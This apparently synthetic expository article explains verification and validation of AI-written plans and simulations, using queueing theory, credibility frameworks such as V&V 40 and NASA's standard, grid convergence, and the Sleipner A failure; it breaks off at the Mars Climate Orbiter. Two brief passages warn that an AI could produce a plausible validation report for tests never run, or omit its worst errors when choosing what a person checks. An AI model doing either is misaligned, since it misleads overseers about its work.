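# Verification and validation of AI-written analyses and plans

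## Verification, validation and the steps from a request to a plan

Verification and validation are the two checks that engineers and scientists make on a model before they rely on it. In verification, they check that they implemented and solved the model correctly. In validation, they check how well the model represents the real world for a stated use. Both come from computer simulation and software engineering, but they apply equally to AI-written analyses and plans, because almost any plan contains a model, even if it is one line of arithmetic.

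In an invented example, the manager of a walk-in clinic asks an AI system how many doctors the clinic needs. The manager says that about five patients come each hour, a consultation takes about ten minutes, and nobody should have to wait. The AI answers that one doctor is enough and nobody will wait, because five patients at ten minutes each make 50 minutes of work in every hour.

The arithmetic is right. The conclusion would be right too if patients came exactly twelve minutes apart and every consultation took exactly ten. In a real walk-in clinic three people may arrive within five minutes and then nobody for half an hour, and the doctor cannot save up the idle half hour for the next rush. Queueing theory has a standard model for this, the single-server queue, in which patients arrive at random moments (a Poisson process) and consultation times vary at random around their average (an exponential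 distribution). If λ patients arrive per hour and the doctor can see μ per hour, the long-run average wait before a consultation is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)) = 5 / (6 × 1) hours = 50 minutes.

The match with the 50 minutes of work is a coincidence of these numbers.

That formula is also a model with its own assumptions. It assumes that consultation times are exponentially distributed with an average of ten minutes, which implies that nearly one consultation in ten ends within a minute. Few doctors would find that realistic. If every consultation lasts exactly ten minutes and only the arrivals vary, the average wait falls to 25 minutes. If a few very long consultations raise the standard deviation to twice the mean, the average wait rises to 125 minutes. The formula also gives a long-run average, and a queue with these rates approaches its long-run state on a time scale of about 22 hours. A clinic session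 starts with an empty waiting room and may end after four hours, so its patients would probably wait less than the formula predicts.

*History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) describes a real queue with the same difficulty. For a 1972 dissertation, Harold Anderson analysed the jobs that users sent to an experimental computer at IBM. The arrivals fitted a Poisson process, but the service times had long tails and did not fit an exponential distribution, so he built a simulation instead of using the formulas. Another dissertation from those years kept the exponential assumption, and its author observed that the real system was far more variable than his model.

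### How the two words got their meanings

Some early simulation authors swapped the words "verification" and "validation", and others used one word for both ideas. A much-cited 1967 article by Naylor and Finger had "verification" in its title but dealt with methods of validation. Sargent and Balci credit Fishman and Kiviat with perhaps the first clear definitions, in 1968: verification determines whether a model behaves as the experimenter assumes it does, and validation tests whether it reasonably approximates a real system.

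Software engineers came to a similar pair of checks because they kept seeing well-made programs fail their users. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, described an order-processing system whose programmers had structured the code beautifully without working out what the system as a whole had to do. It was more error-prone and frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure before it. Boehm thought that an engineer who turns an arbitrary specification (a precise statement of what a program must satisfy) into a correct program has done only part of the job. His short wording for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and for validation, "Am I building the right product?" The course slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) set these questions beside formal definitions from his 1984 article.

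People who solve equations by computer adapted the wording. *Verification of Codes and Calculations* (Roache, 1998), a paper on simulating fluid flow, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations", and credits Boehm and the aerodynamicist Frederick Blottner. Blottner's *Accurate Navier-Stokes results for the hypersonic flow over a spherical Nosetip* gives an example of verification. He computed the same flow on three grids and used the differences between the answers to estimate how far each was from the exact solution of the equations.

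Roache admits that it was originally arbitrary which check was called verification and which validation. The distinction itself is between numerical errors and errors of conceptual modelling. His example is a program for incompressible flow, in which the density of the air stays constant. If someone applies it to a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound, the results will disagree with experiment even though the program has no fault. He concludes that nobody can validate a code as such, only a calculation or a range of calculations made with it. By the same reasoning, an AI system's good record on clinic staffing would be weak evidence that its plans for a harbour are sound.

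Later professional definitions of validation include this dependence on the model's purpose. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, use the US Department of Defense's definitions, with an amendment to the definition of verification by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Under these definitions, validation determines how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". They interpret this as only measuring the gap between computed and experimental results, while the defence community also includes judging whether the gap is small enough for the application. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, shares the defence community's view, since he requires "a satisfactory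 range of accuracy" for the intended application. The difference matters little as long as someone does both. A ten-minute error in the predicted wait may not matter to a manager choosing between one doctor and two, but it would matter a good deal to one who wants to print waiting times on a sign. Credibility standards exist to settle how much evidence each use requires.

### Sargent's scheme

Robert Sargent first drew his scheme of the modelling process in a 1981 report for the US Air Force, and simulation textbooks and tutorials still use it. The scheme starts with the problem entity, which is the real or proposed system, policy or other thing that somebody wants to understand. An analyst develops a conceptual model of it, made up of assumptions, quantities and relations. A programmer then turns the conceptual model into code, called the computerized model. Experiments with the code lead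 to conclusions about the problem entity. Data are at the centre of the scheme because every stage uses them.

Each connection has its own check. *Conceptual model validation* tests whether the conceptual model's theories and assumptions are correct and whether it represents the real situation reasonably for its purpose. For the clinic, this means asking whether patients really come at even intervals. The AI's plan fails here, before anything is computed. *Computerized model verification* checks the code against the conceptual model. *Operational validation* compares the code's output with the real situation, for instance by comparing simulated waits with recorded ones. *Data validity* concerns the numbers used throughout. The "ten minutes" in the manager's request, for example, might come from a month of timed consultations or from somebody's impression.

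Sargent adds two warnings that matter for plans. A model must be validated separately for each question, so a queue model that predicts average waits well in an ordinary week needs another check before anyone uses it to predict the longest wait in a flu epidemic. When a model's output disagrees with reality, the cause may lie at any earlier stage, including the data, so a failed operational validation reveals a problem but not its cause.

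### The links in an AI-written plan

A person who asks an AI system for a plan often sees only the request and the recommendation. There are more links between the two, and after the recommendation, than there are in Sargent's scheme.

| Link | Error possible there | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the AI's reading of it | Misreading | The manager wants a limit on every patient's wait; the AI takes this as a limit on the average |
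| Reading to conceptual model | False or missing assumption | Patients arrive at even intervals |
| Conceptual model to code | Programming error | The program takes "10" as patients per hour instead of minutes per patient |
| Code to result | Numerical error | The simulation covers twenty patients, too few for a stable average |
| Result to recommended action | Wrong inference | The average wait is short, so the plan promises that nobody will wait long |
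| Action to outcome | Poor execution, or a change in conditions | Word of the short queue draws patients from the next town |

The request can itself be at fault, if the manager asks about doctors when the real bottleneck is the reception desk.

Good software removes only some of these errors. Leaving aside whether the equations suit the problem, Roache lists five places where mistakes can enter a test calculation: the code, its instructions, the problem set-up, the benchmark and the interpretation of the results. Thorough code verification deals with the first two. The other three depend on the user, so they can go wrong again in every new application. When an AI system writes the input for a well-tested simulator, the AI is that user, and the simulator's good record is not evidence that the set-up is correct.

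Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often the set-up fails in MOOSE, a widely used program for solving physical equations. A MOOSE input file lists the terms of the equations one by one. Three language models each wrote input files for 220 requests, and the researchers compared the files with versions written by experts. Depending on the model, 39% to 56% of the files that ran to completion contained a *formulation error*, meaning that the code ran but solved a different problem from the one requested.

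Formulation errors do not fit neatly into the division between verification and validation. Suppose the clinic manager mentions that urgent cases go first, and the AI writes a simulation that serves patients in order of arrival. The program may implement the AI's conceptual model correctly, so checking the code against that model finds no error. The model may also describe some other clinic accurately. Even a comparison with this clinic's records could miss the fault. If urgent and routine consultations follow the same distribution of lengths, and the doctor never interrupts one, the average wait over all patients is the same under both rules. The comparison would reveal the fault only if it looked at urgent patients' waits separately.

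Researchers give this check different names. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) uses "validation" for checking that a model specification agrees with the description of the problem, and "verification" for testing the code. Song and colleagues place their check before both, because ordinary verification and validation assume that the input file states the equations its author intended. *MOOSEnger* (2026), which presents an AI agent for the same MOOSE software, reports two scores on ten test problems. All ten input files matched the request, but two failed the physics test, one because it gave function names where MOOSE required numbers. The perfect score for matching calls for some caution because, according to Song and colleagues, a language model judged the matches. A file can state the right problem but fail to solve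 it, or solve the wrong problem without error, and checking for one fault does not reveal the other. The comparison of request and code therefore needs to be a separate check, after verification of the calculation and before validation.

### Other uses of the same words

Machine-learning engineers hold back part of their data as a "validation set" and use it to compare versions of a model and choose settings. This set usually comes from the same collection as the training data, so a good score means that the model works on similar data. If the collection misrepresents the world, so does the validation set. A model can therefore score well and still need validation in the simulation sense.

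In AI training, a "verifier" is a program, or sometimes another AI model, that scores answers, for example by comparing them with a known solution or running tests on code. Training then rewards the answers that score well. A high score is evidence only about what the verifier tests. A verifier that checked only the multiplication in the clinic plan would have given it full marks.

In software engineering, validation roughly means that the product meets the customer's need. The standard from the engineers' association IEEE (2004) distinguishes conformity with the requirements of each activity from fitness for the intended use. A manager may accept a staffing program as exactly what the clinic ordered even if its predicted waits are off by half an hour. Usage varies even within the field. *Requirements Verification and Validation* formally defines validation as ensuring that finished software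 complies with its requirements, which a simulation scientist would consider closer to verification.

The word "valid" also needs care in simulation papers. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, report that an AI agent built valid factory models in 93 of 108 attempts. By "valid" they mean that the model behaved like a reference model, by criteria fixed before the runs. They leave validation against the real factory to the human modeller. Their test is useful because the remaining failures all ran without reporting errors but gave wrong answers, and only the comparison with reference models revealed all of them. But two models can agree because they share a false assumption. Roache faced the same situation with simplified and full equations of flow, and proposed calling agreement between the two "justification" and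 keeping "validation" for agreement with experiment.

### When the calculation and the prediction part company

A correct calculation and a good prediction can each occur without the other. Suppose the clinic does behave like the standard queue, with an average wait of 50 minutes.

| | Prediction matches the clinic | Prediction misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Model solved correctly** | A queue simulation with random arrivals gives about 50 minutes | The AI's one-line plan gives no wait |
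| **Model solved wrongly** | A program with two slips that cancel gives 48 minutes | A program that confuses minutes with hours gives a wait of several days |

Two slips can nearly cancel if the program loses every fifth patient, so that four arrive per hour instead of five, and books twelve minutes for each consultation instead of ten. The formula then gives 4 / (5 × 1) hours, or 48 minutes. The true average is 50, so a manager who compared the result with the clinic's records would probably miss both errors. If arrivals then rise by a tenth, the true average wait goes up to 110 minutes, but the program predicts 88.

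Oberkampf and colleagues warn that several errors can offset one another and make a result look validated, so they make verification the first step of validation. Roache likewise wants a code fully verified before anyone compares its results with experimental data.

Verification would not catch every lucky match, because the fault may lie in the conceptual model. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) gives the example of a forest-fire simulation that is correct in the aggregate but wrong about how wind carries embers, so the simulated fire spreads in the wrong direction. The simulation might be good enough to estimate the total area burned, but a fire chief who used it to decide where to send crews would send them to the wrong side of the forest.

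## Deciding how much evidence a plan needs

The forest-fire simulation could work well for one purpose and badly for another, so nobody can judge a plan without knowing its purpose. Engineers who assess simulations therefore first write down the *context of use*, which covers the question people will use the model to answer, the decision it will inform and the conditions in which they will apply it. They also write down the consequences of a wrong answer.

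A clinic manager might need to decide how many doctors should work on weekday mornings next spring. A queue simulation will predict the average wait in ordinary weeks with one, two or three doctors, and the manager will use the results together with last spring's records. If the manager schedules too few doctors, patients wait for an hour or more and some go home untreated, including perhaps someone who is seriously ill. Scheduling too many means the clinic pays a doctor to sit idle.

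The manager can work out from these few lines how accurate the model has to be. In the standard queueing model, adding a second doctor who shares the same waiting room cuts the average wait from 50 minutes to about two. If 10% more patients come than the manager assumed, the average wait is still under three minutes with two doctors, compared with 110 minutes with one. A manager who wants short waits would choose two doctors either way, so a rough count of arrivals is enough for this question.

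It is best to write all this before reading the plan, because AI-written plans tend to look finished, and a manager who has already read one may settle for whatever checks it passes. NAFEMS, an association of engineers who use simulation, also notes that setting requirements before running any simulation limits how much simulation, physical testing and documentation a project needs.

The people who will use the results do not always want to decide how much evidence is needed. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons, tried out a revised version of its own assessment method on four projects. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reports that customers were sometimes unwilling to state what level of evidence they wanted and tended to leave the decision to the simulation experts. The equivalent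 for the clinic would be to ask the AI system how much checking its own plan needs.

### Influence and consequence

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) turned this first step into a procedure in V&V 40, its 2018 standard for models of medical devices. According to Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, device makers had relied on in-house practices, and the lack of agreement on how much validation was enough had limited the use of models, particularly with regulators. ASME and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed the framework with device companies and software providers.

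Under V&V 40, a team states the question and the context of use, then rates two factors. *Model influence* is how much weight the model's output has in the decision compared with all the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how severe the harm would be if the decision were wrong. Together they determine the *model risk*, and a higher risk requires the team to collect stronger evidence. The *Context of Use Table*, a one-page form for the same kind of assessment, includes a useful question for rating influence: how might the decision change if there were no model?

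Suppose a company simulates blood flow through a heart pump to predict damage to blood cells. If it also runs many bench tests with real blood, the simulation has modest influence, and the tests would probably expose a bad prediction. If the simulation replaces the tests, the same code has high influence. The consequence of a bad prediction depends on the patient, because a pump used for a few hours of surgery has less time to do damage than one that runs for months.

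Neither rating includes the chance that the model is wrong, which is unknown because nobody has examined the model yet. Influence is used instead, as a measure of how easily an error in the model could affect the decision.

The team then sets a goal for each of 13 credibility factors, which cover verification, validation and the relevance of the validation tests to the intended use. For the number of test samples, the standard's example gradations range from one sample, to several, to enough for statistical analysis. If the team lacks the resources to meet these goals, it can change the context of use, for example by bringing back bench tests so that less depends on the model.

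V&V 40 does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires. NAFEMS explains that the committee thought each organisation should take responsibility for determining and communicating its own risk. This makes the method easy to apply in other fields, and ASME (2026) now recommends the standard to systems engineers and project managers generally. It also means that two companies using the same model for the same purpose can require different amounts of evidence.

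### What the engineering frameworks grade

NASA wrote its standard for models after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current revision, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has a five-by-five matrix of influence against consequence. Projects in the red boxes should follow the standard completely, those in the yellow boxes follow it at management's discretion, and those in the green boxes have no pressing reason to follow it.

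The model is graded separately on eleven factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. Five concern how the model was developed: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and process management. The other six concern a particular use of the model: how well it fits earlier uses, where the inputs came from, how uncertainty is treated, how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs, and again technical review and process management. A model that meets most but not all of the conditions for a level gets the level below.

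For validation, the levels are:

- Level 1: the conceptual model is sound and addresses the stated problem.
- Level 2: results agree with measurements from a representative system, for at least some of the important outputs.
- Level 3: all important outputs agree with measurements from the real system in a representative environment, over a significant part of its operating range.
- Level 4: all outputs agree with measurements from the real system in its actual operating environment, over the whole range.

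A model cannot pass level 1 by matching data alone. NASA (2026) points out in its handbook for the standard that many space missions cannot reach level 4 until they fly, because only one vehicle will ever exist. The same limit applies to a clinic that has not opened yet.

Earlier revisions combined the factors for development and use in one assessment. Separating them suits AI-written work, because the MOOSE program could earn high grades for its development while a new input file that an AI system wrote for it has no record.

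Sandia's method is older than V&V 40 and narrower, because Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano designed it for programs that solve physical equations (*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, 2007). Assessors score six elements from 0 to 3: geometric detail, the physics in the model, verification of the code, verification of the solution, validation, and the analysis of uncertainty. They may give fractional scores such as 1.5, which NASA does not allow. To reflect the rule that verification comes first, the scores for validation and uncertainty can be at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores.

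Both organisations advise against combining the grades. Oberkampf and colleagues compare an average score to estimating the strength of a chain by averaging its links. They accept that managers will want a summary, so they suggest always giving the minimum, average and maximum together. In their example with four subsystems, these are 0, 1.1 and 2, and a manager can use the zero to decide where to look.

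According to NAFEMS, Sandia's method has no link to decisions, NASA's prescribes a level for every risk, and V&V 40 leaves the choice to the user. The documents only partly support this. In Sandia's 2007 version, each column heading named a use, from exploratory studies at level 0 to decisions based on simulation at level 3. The 2013 revision deleted those headings, along with the word "maturity", because users disliked the implied grading. Under NASA's current standard, programme managers and a technical authority decide which levels are acceptable.

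The US Department of Defense ends its process with a decision instead of a set of grades. This decision, called *accreditation*, officially certifies that a model and its data are acceptable for a specific purpose. Department policy requires it for models that support the department's decisions, and a military standard, MIL-STD-3022, provides templates for the plans and reports. In its handbook, NASA recommends one of the standard's appendices as a template for its own projects. A named official vouches for an accredited model, but readers can learn little from the certificate alone about which evidence was strong and which was weak.

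### Frameworks for AI, and which rules bind

The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational models in device submissions follows the approach of V&V 40 and sorts evidence into eight categories, from code verification to comparison with patients. It covers models built on physical or biological mechanisms but not stand-alone machine-learning models.

For AI in drug submissions the FDA published a separate draft on 7 January 2025. The law firm Faegre Drinker summarised it in *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025). A company following the draft goes through seven steps:

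1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

Two hypothetical cases in the draft show how the third step works. In one, an AI model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home and which need monitoring in hospital for a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks the fill level of vials of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the factory independently measures a sample of vials from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and brings the risk down to medium. If a model falls short at the seventh step, the company can add other evidence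 so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, put controls around it or narrow its use instead of scrapping it.

The FDA's framework is still a nonbinding draft, according to *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs that was updated on 18 October 2026. It excludes drug discovery and internal operations such as resource allocation, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). A hospital's AI-written rota would therefore fall outside it, but the hospital could still use the seven steps.

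The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, uses "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" to mean the checks on an AI system over its whole life. Organisations that follow its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describe the system's purpose and setting, choose measurements and act on the results. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so users still have to decide that themselves. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, working on verification and validation for machine learning.

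None of these AI frameworks quite fits a chatbot that writes a staffing simulation. NASA's 2026 handbook offers the most useful guidance. It distinguishes AI that is itself the model, AI that supplies a model's inputs and AI that automates part of the modelling work. The first should meet the same standard as any other model that predicts a real system, with extra evidence about its training data. NASA considers its standard less applicable to chatbots themselves. But a simulation written by a chatbot predicts a real system, so it seems reasonable to grade the simulation by the ordinary factors and treat the chatbot as its programmer.

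| Framework | What people assess | Form of the result | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| V&V 40 | 13 credibility factors | Comparison with goals that the organisation set | Voluntary |
| NASA's standard | 5 factors for development, 6 for use | Level 0 to 4 for each | Binding where a NASA directive or contract cites it |
| Sandia's maturity model | 6 elements of a simulation project | Level 0 to 3 for each | Internal tool |
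| Defence accreditation | Evidence for one named purpose | Official acceptance | Binding on the department |
| FDA device guidance (2023) | 8 categories of evidence | Reviewers' judgement of adequacy | Nonbinding |
| FDA draft on AI (2025) | An AI model's output for one context of use | Adequate or not | Draft, nonbinding |
| NIST's framework (2023) | Risks of an AI system | No grade | Voluntary |

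"Nonbinding" is weaker in form than in practice. A drug company may ignore the FDA's guidance, but it must still persuade the FDA.

### One staffing model in two uses

Suppose an AI system writes a queue simulation with random arrivals for the clinic and uses it to produce a weekly rota. At first the manager treats the rota as a suggestion and compares it with two years of recorded arrivals and waits. The model's influence is minor by NASA's definitions, because most of the information comes from the real clinic. Six months later the manager, short of time, lets the system send the rota straight to the doctors. The model's influence is now controlling, because nobody consults the records any more and the model is the only source of information.

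A bad rota has the same consequence in both periods. If the worst likely result is a minor injury from delayed treatment, the consequence is moderate on NASA's scale. That puts the suggested rota in a green box of the matrix and the automatic rota in a red one, although the code is the same. If the clinic also takes patients who could suffer severe injury while they wait, even the suggested rota moves to yellow.

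NASA does not set levels for clinics, but a manager might reasonably choose level 1 for the suggestion and level 3 for the automatic rota. Those levels would mean roughly the following.

| Factor | Suggestion (level 1) | Automatic rota (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The manager knows where the main figures came from | Every figure has a documented source, and the important ones are accurate enough |
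| Verification | Somebody tries a few simple cases and notes the results | Tests cover every part of the program, including breaks and sick leave |
| Validation | The assumptions match the way the clinic works | Simulated waits match recorded waits on quiet days, on Mondays and in flu weeks |
| Uncertainty | A list of things that might be wrong | A range around each predicted wait |
| Sensitivity | A rough idea of which inputs matter | Measured effects for many inputs, including many of the important ones |
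| Review | A colleague reads it | Somebody independent of the project reviews it |

The original plan, with one doctor and evenly spaced patients, would get level 0 for validation and fail in both uses.

The stricter column is reasonable even for a rota, because the automatic system faces harder decisions than the manager did. Suppose the clinic wants an average wait below 30 minutes. By the standard queue formula, one doctor is enough for up to 4.5 arrivals an hour. The manager asked about mornings with five arrivals an hour, when choosing two doctors was safe against a 10% error. The automatic system must also handle mornings close to the limit. If the forecast is 4.4 patients an hour, the formula gives an average wait of 27.5 minutes, so the system schedules one doctor. If 10% more patients come than forecast, the average wait rises to about 42 minutes.

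The word "suggestion" can also mislead. A manager who approves every rota unread has given the model controlling influence, regardless of the written procedure. A record of how often the manager changed a suggestion, and why, would be better evidence of the model's influence than the procedure. If a chain of forty clinics adopts the same automatic rota, one false assumption can also leave all forty short of doctors on the same morning, and a rating of one clinic's decision would not account for that risk.

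### Whether graded models predict better

To test these frameworks directly, researchers could grade many models, record their predictions, and later compare the errors of the high-graded and low-graded ones. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would be hard to run where the frameworks matter most, because people use models of spacecraft and weapons when they cannot test the real thing often.

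Oberkampf and colleagues, who designed the scores, expect accuracy usually to rise with them, but they found that users commonly and wrongly took a higher score to mean a more accurate prediction. In their example, analysts who had ignored uncertainty begin to study how the strength of welded joints varies. The score for uncertainty rises from 0 to 1. The predictions are exactly as accurate as before, but the person deciding now knows how far variation in weld strength could shift the predictions.

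Sandia's later experience casts doubt on the scores as measurements. After three versions of the method, Hills and colleagues still saw significant inconsistency between assessments and an apparent lack of impact. They rewrote the descriptions, gave the assessors nine hours of formal training and ran the four trials, but the feedback still included the complaint that the method was "too complicated, too subjective". A score that depends heavily on who assigns it is unlikely to be a good guide to the size of a model's errors.

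ESRD, a company that sells simulation software, objects more broadly that the ASME and NASA standards require evidence that people carried out the right activities, while a decision-maker needs to know whether the predictions are accurate enough. This objection is fair for factors such as process management, but less so for NASA's validation factor, where every level above 1 requires agreement with measurements by criteria set beforehand. However, the minimum for agreement is only some overlap between the model's uncertainty range and the data's, so a model with a very wide range can pass more easily than a precise one.

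Projects may also fill in the forms without doing the work. NASA's software handbook explains that some requirements in an earlier version of the agency's standard concerned only documentation, so a project that had done nothing could meet them by clearly saying so. The 2026 handbook warns that compliance with the standard does not correlate with reaching any particular level of credibility. AI makes the problem worse because a language model can write a complete and plausible validation report in minutes, whether or not anyone ran the tests. A finished form used to show at least that somebody had spent time on the model. The best protection is probably the requirement at the top of both scales that independent people reproduce the results, since they cannot do that from a report alone.

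The frameworks' defenders reply that grades are meant to show the decision-maker where a project falls short. In the 2007 example from Sandia, a project scores 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the six elements, and its intended use requires 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Even if the scores are only rough, the analysis of uncertainty clearly needs attention first, at 0 against a required 3. An honest report that no work has been done is also useful to the decision-maker. Teams in the 2013 trials saw value in the process and talked more with their customers, which gives this reply some support and makes it a better-supported reason for grading than any gain in accuracy.

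Some plans do not deserve a full investigation. In a talk at Sandia on how much evidence is enough, Pilch (2006) offered two options. The first is to set the rigour according to the customer's tolerance for risk. The second is to accept the rigour that the budget allows and tell the customer what risk remains. A clinic manager who cannot pay for level 3 could take the second option and keep the rota as a suggestion, with a note that nobody has compared its predictions with what happened in a flu week.

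## Checking the calculation

Once the clinic manager has decided how much evidence the rota needs, the first thing to check is the calculation. This has two parts. *Code verification* means testing whether a program solves its equations correctly, and *solution verification* means estimating the numerical error in one run. A correct program can still give a poor answer if the run uses a coarse grid or too few simulated patients. Roache complains that buyers of a "really good code" often expect to be able to skip solution verification.

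### Testing the program

The simplest test is to run the calculation on a problem with a known answer. For the clinic's queue, the standard formula gives an average wait of 50 minutes, so the simulated average must approach 50 minutes as the run gets longer.

Complicated equations rarely have known solutions, so in the *method of manufactured solutions*, engineers choose a solution first and work backwards to the problem. For example, in steady heat flow along a rod, the second derivative of the temperature T must equal a source term s that the engineer supplies. The engineer picks T = sin x, for no physical reason. Its second derivative is −sin x, so the engineer enters s = −sin x and the matching temperatures at the two ends of the rod. The exact solution is now sin x, and any difference between it and the program's output is error.

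Some error is normal, because the program calculates temperatures only at the points of a grid. The test is how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. In a second-order method, the error is proportional to the square of the grid spacing, so halving the spacing should cut it to a quarter. If the error only halves, the program probably has a mistake. *Verification*, an encyclopedia entry by Roy, works through this test for heat flow in a plate, on grids from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. The observed order approaches two on the finer grids, as it should.

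The test is very sensitive. Roache reports that in a commercial program for groundwater flow, an error in a single corner cell reduced the whole calculation to first order. He also describes using the method on about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that another program had generated. Nobody could have checked that code by reading it, but the test verified it convincingly. Roache considers reading the source code neither necessary nor sufficient for verification, which is encouraging when AI writes code faster than people can read it.

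However, the test covers only the features and values that the tester tries. Roache mentions programs with wrongly declared variables that gave correct results only for whole numbers. Similarly, a clinic program that dropped fractions of a minute would pass a test with ten-minute consultations but give wrong results for consultations of seven and a half minutes.

### Measuring the error in one run

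For a real problem nobody knows the exact answer, so engineers estimate the error by solving the problem several times on finer and finer grids. Suppose an engineer simulates the air flowing into a jet engine and wants the pressure recovery, the fraction of its pressure that the air keeps. Three runs, each with half the grid spacing of the one before, give these results:

| Relative grid spacing | Result | Change from the previous run |
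|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.900 | |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.015 |

The first step is to find how fast the results are settling down. The second change is a quarter of the first. Since each halving of the spacing divides the change by four, and four is two squared, the observed order of accuracy is 2:

p = ln(0.060 / 0.015) / ln 2 = 2

The second step is to estimate where the results are heading. If every further halving also divides the change by four, the remaining changes will be 0.015/4, 0.015/16 and so on, which add up to 0.005. The engineer can get the same sum from a short formula, known as Richardson extrapolation:

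0.975 + 0.015 / (2² − 1) = 0.980

The third step turns the estimated error into a cautious margin. Roache proposed the *grid convergence index* for this purpose in *A method for uniform reporting of grid refinement studies*. It takes the relative change between the two finest runs, divides it by the same 2² − 1, and multiplies the result by a safety factor:

1.25 × (0.015 / 0.975) / (2² − 1) = 0.0064, or about 0.64%

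The engineer can report 0.975 with a margin of about 0.006 either way, a range that includes the extrapolated 0.980. Roache explains that without a safety factor the margin would be like a 50% error band on experimental data, which he considers inadequate. He recommends a factor of 1.25 for careful studies with three or more grids and 3 for studies with only two. A factor of 3 would give a margin of 1.5% here. With only two runs, the engineer can't calculate the observed order and has to assume it.

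*Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, the NPARC Alliance's tutorial on flow simulation, gives a less tidy example from an inlet, with results of 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on successively finer grids. The observed order is 1.79, compared with a theoretical order of 2, and the index on the finest grid is 0.10%. To check whether the grids are fine enough for the theory to apply, the tutorial divides the index for the two coarser grids by 2^p times the index for the two finer ones, where p is the observed order. A ratio near 1 suggests that they are.

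That check is weaker than it looks when p comes from the same three runs, because the ratio then reduces to the finest result divided by the middle one and will be near 1 whenever those two results are close. Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one, or doing a fourth run, is more informative. In the invented example, the fourth result should be about 0.979. A result of 0.990 would mean that the error estimate was wrong.

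An AI system may report that "refining the grid changed the result by less than 0.1%". This means little unless the system also reports how much finer the second grid was. In the invented example, reaching the finest grid by reducing the spacing only 5% would change the result by about 0.05%, but the actual error would still be about 0.5%. For this reason, the NPARC tutorial warns against using the change alone as an error estimate.

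The margin also applies to only one output. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) concludes that solution verification is useful only for specified quantities, because one run can be much more accurate for some quantities than for others. The clinic simulation has the same problem, even though it has no grid. Its main numerical error comes from simulating a limited number of patients, and halving that error takes about four times as many patients. A run long enough to estimate the average wait well may be much too short to estimate the longest wait.

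### Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test, 18 minutes after workers heard a loud bang. The total loss was about $700 million. Engineers had calculated the forces in the base by the finite-element method, in which a program divides a structure into small blocks, 23,000 in this case, and solves for the forces on each. Statoil, the owner, found that the calculated shear forces around the failed wall were 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).

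The wall stood beside a small triangular gap between the platform's round cells. Water filled the gap and pressed on the wall, creating a shear force at each end that tended to slice the wall off its supports. The calculated shear force was too low, so the designers left out the steel stirrups that would have resisted it at that height. The wall should have safely held 70 metres of water but failed under about 65. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues calculate in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000) that stirrups would have added about 20 metres to the depth of water it could withstand.

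A refinement study of that part of the mesh could have found the error, but a few lines of arithmetic would have been enough. The water presses evenly along the wall, so by symmetry each end carries half the load. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) obtains the shear force this way and then repeats the computer analysis with several meshes. Part of the danger was in how people extracted the shear force from the run. The forces at the corners of the blocks gave the exact shear even on a basic mesh, but a common method that adds up the stresses across the wall gave a shear force with the wrong sign on coarse meshes. Even on the finest mesh, that method's answers differed by about 20% depending on which side of the cross-section the analyst used.

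The designers' software examined several thousand locations under several hundred loads and listed the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because the software had the wrong force for the ends of this wall, it left those ends off the list. An AI system that chooses which of its own results a person should double-check could leave out its worst errors in the same way.

Better verification alone might not have saved the platform. The design formula also greatly overestimated the wall's strength, predicting failure at 120 metres of water, and a finer mesh would not have corrected that error. Statoil concluded that even correct forces would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed a separate analysis. For the replacement, engineers went back to hand methods from the slide-rule era. By the time new computer results were available, they had designed the whole structure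 and contractors had built most of it.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

Throughout its journey, NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so a program on the ground calculated the push and passed it to the navigators in a file. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program supplied pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

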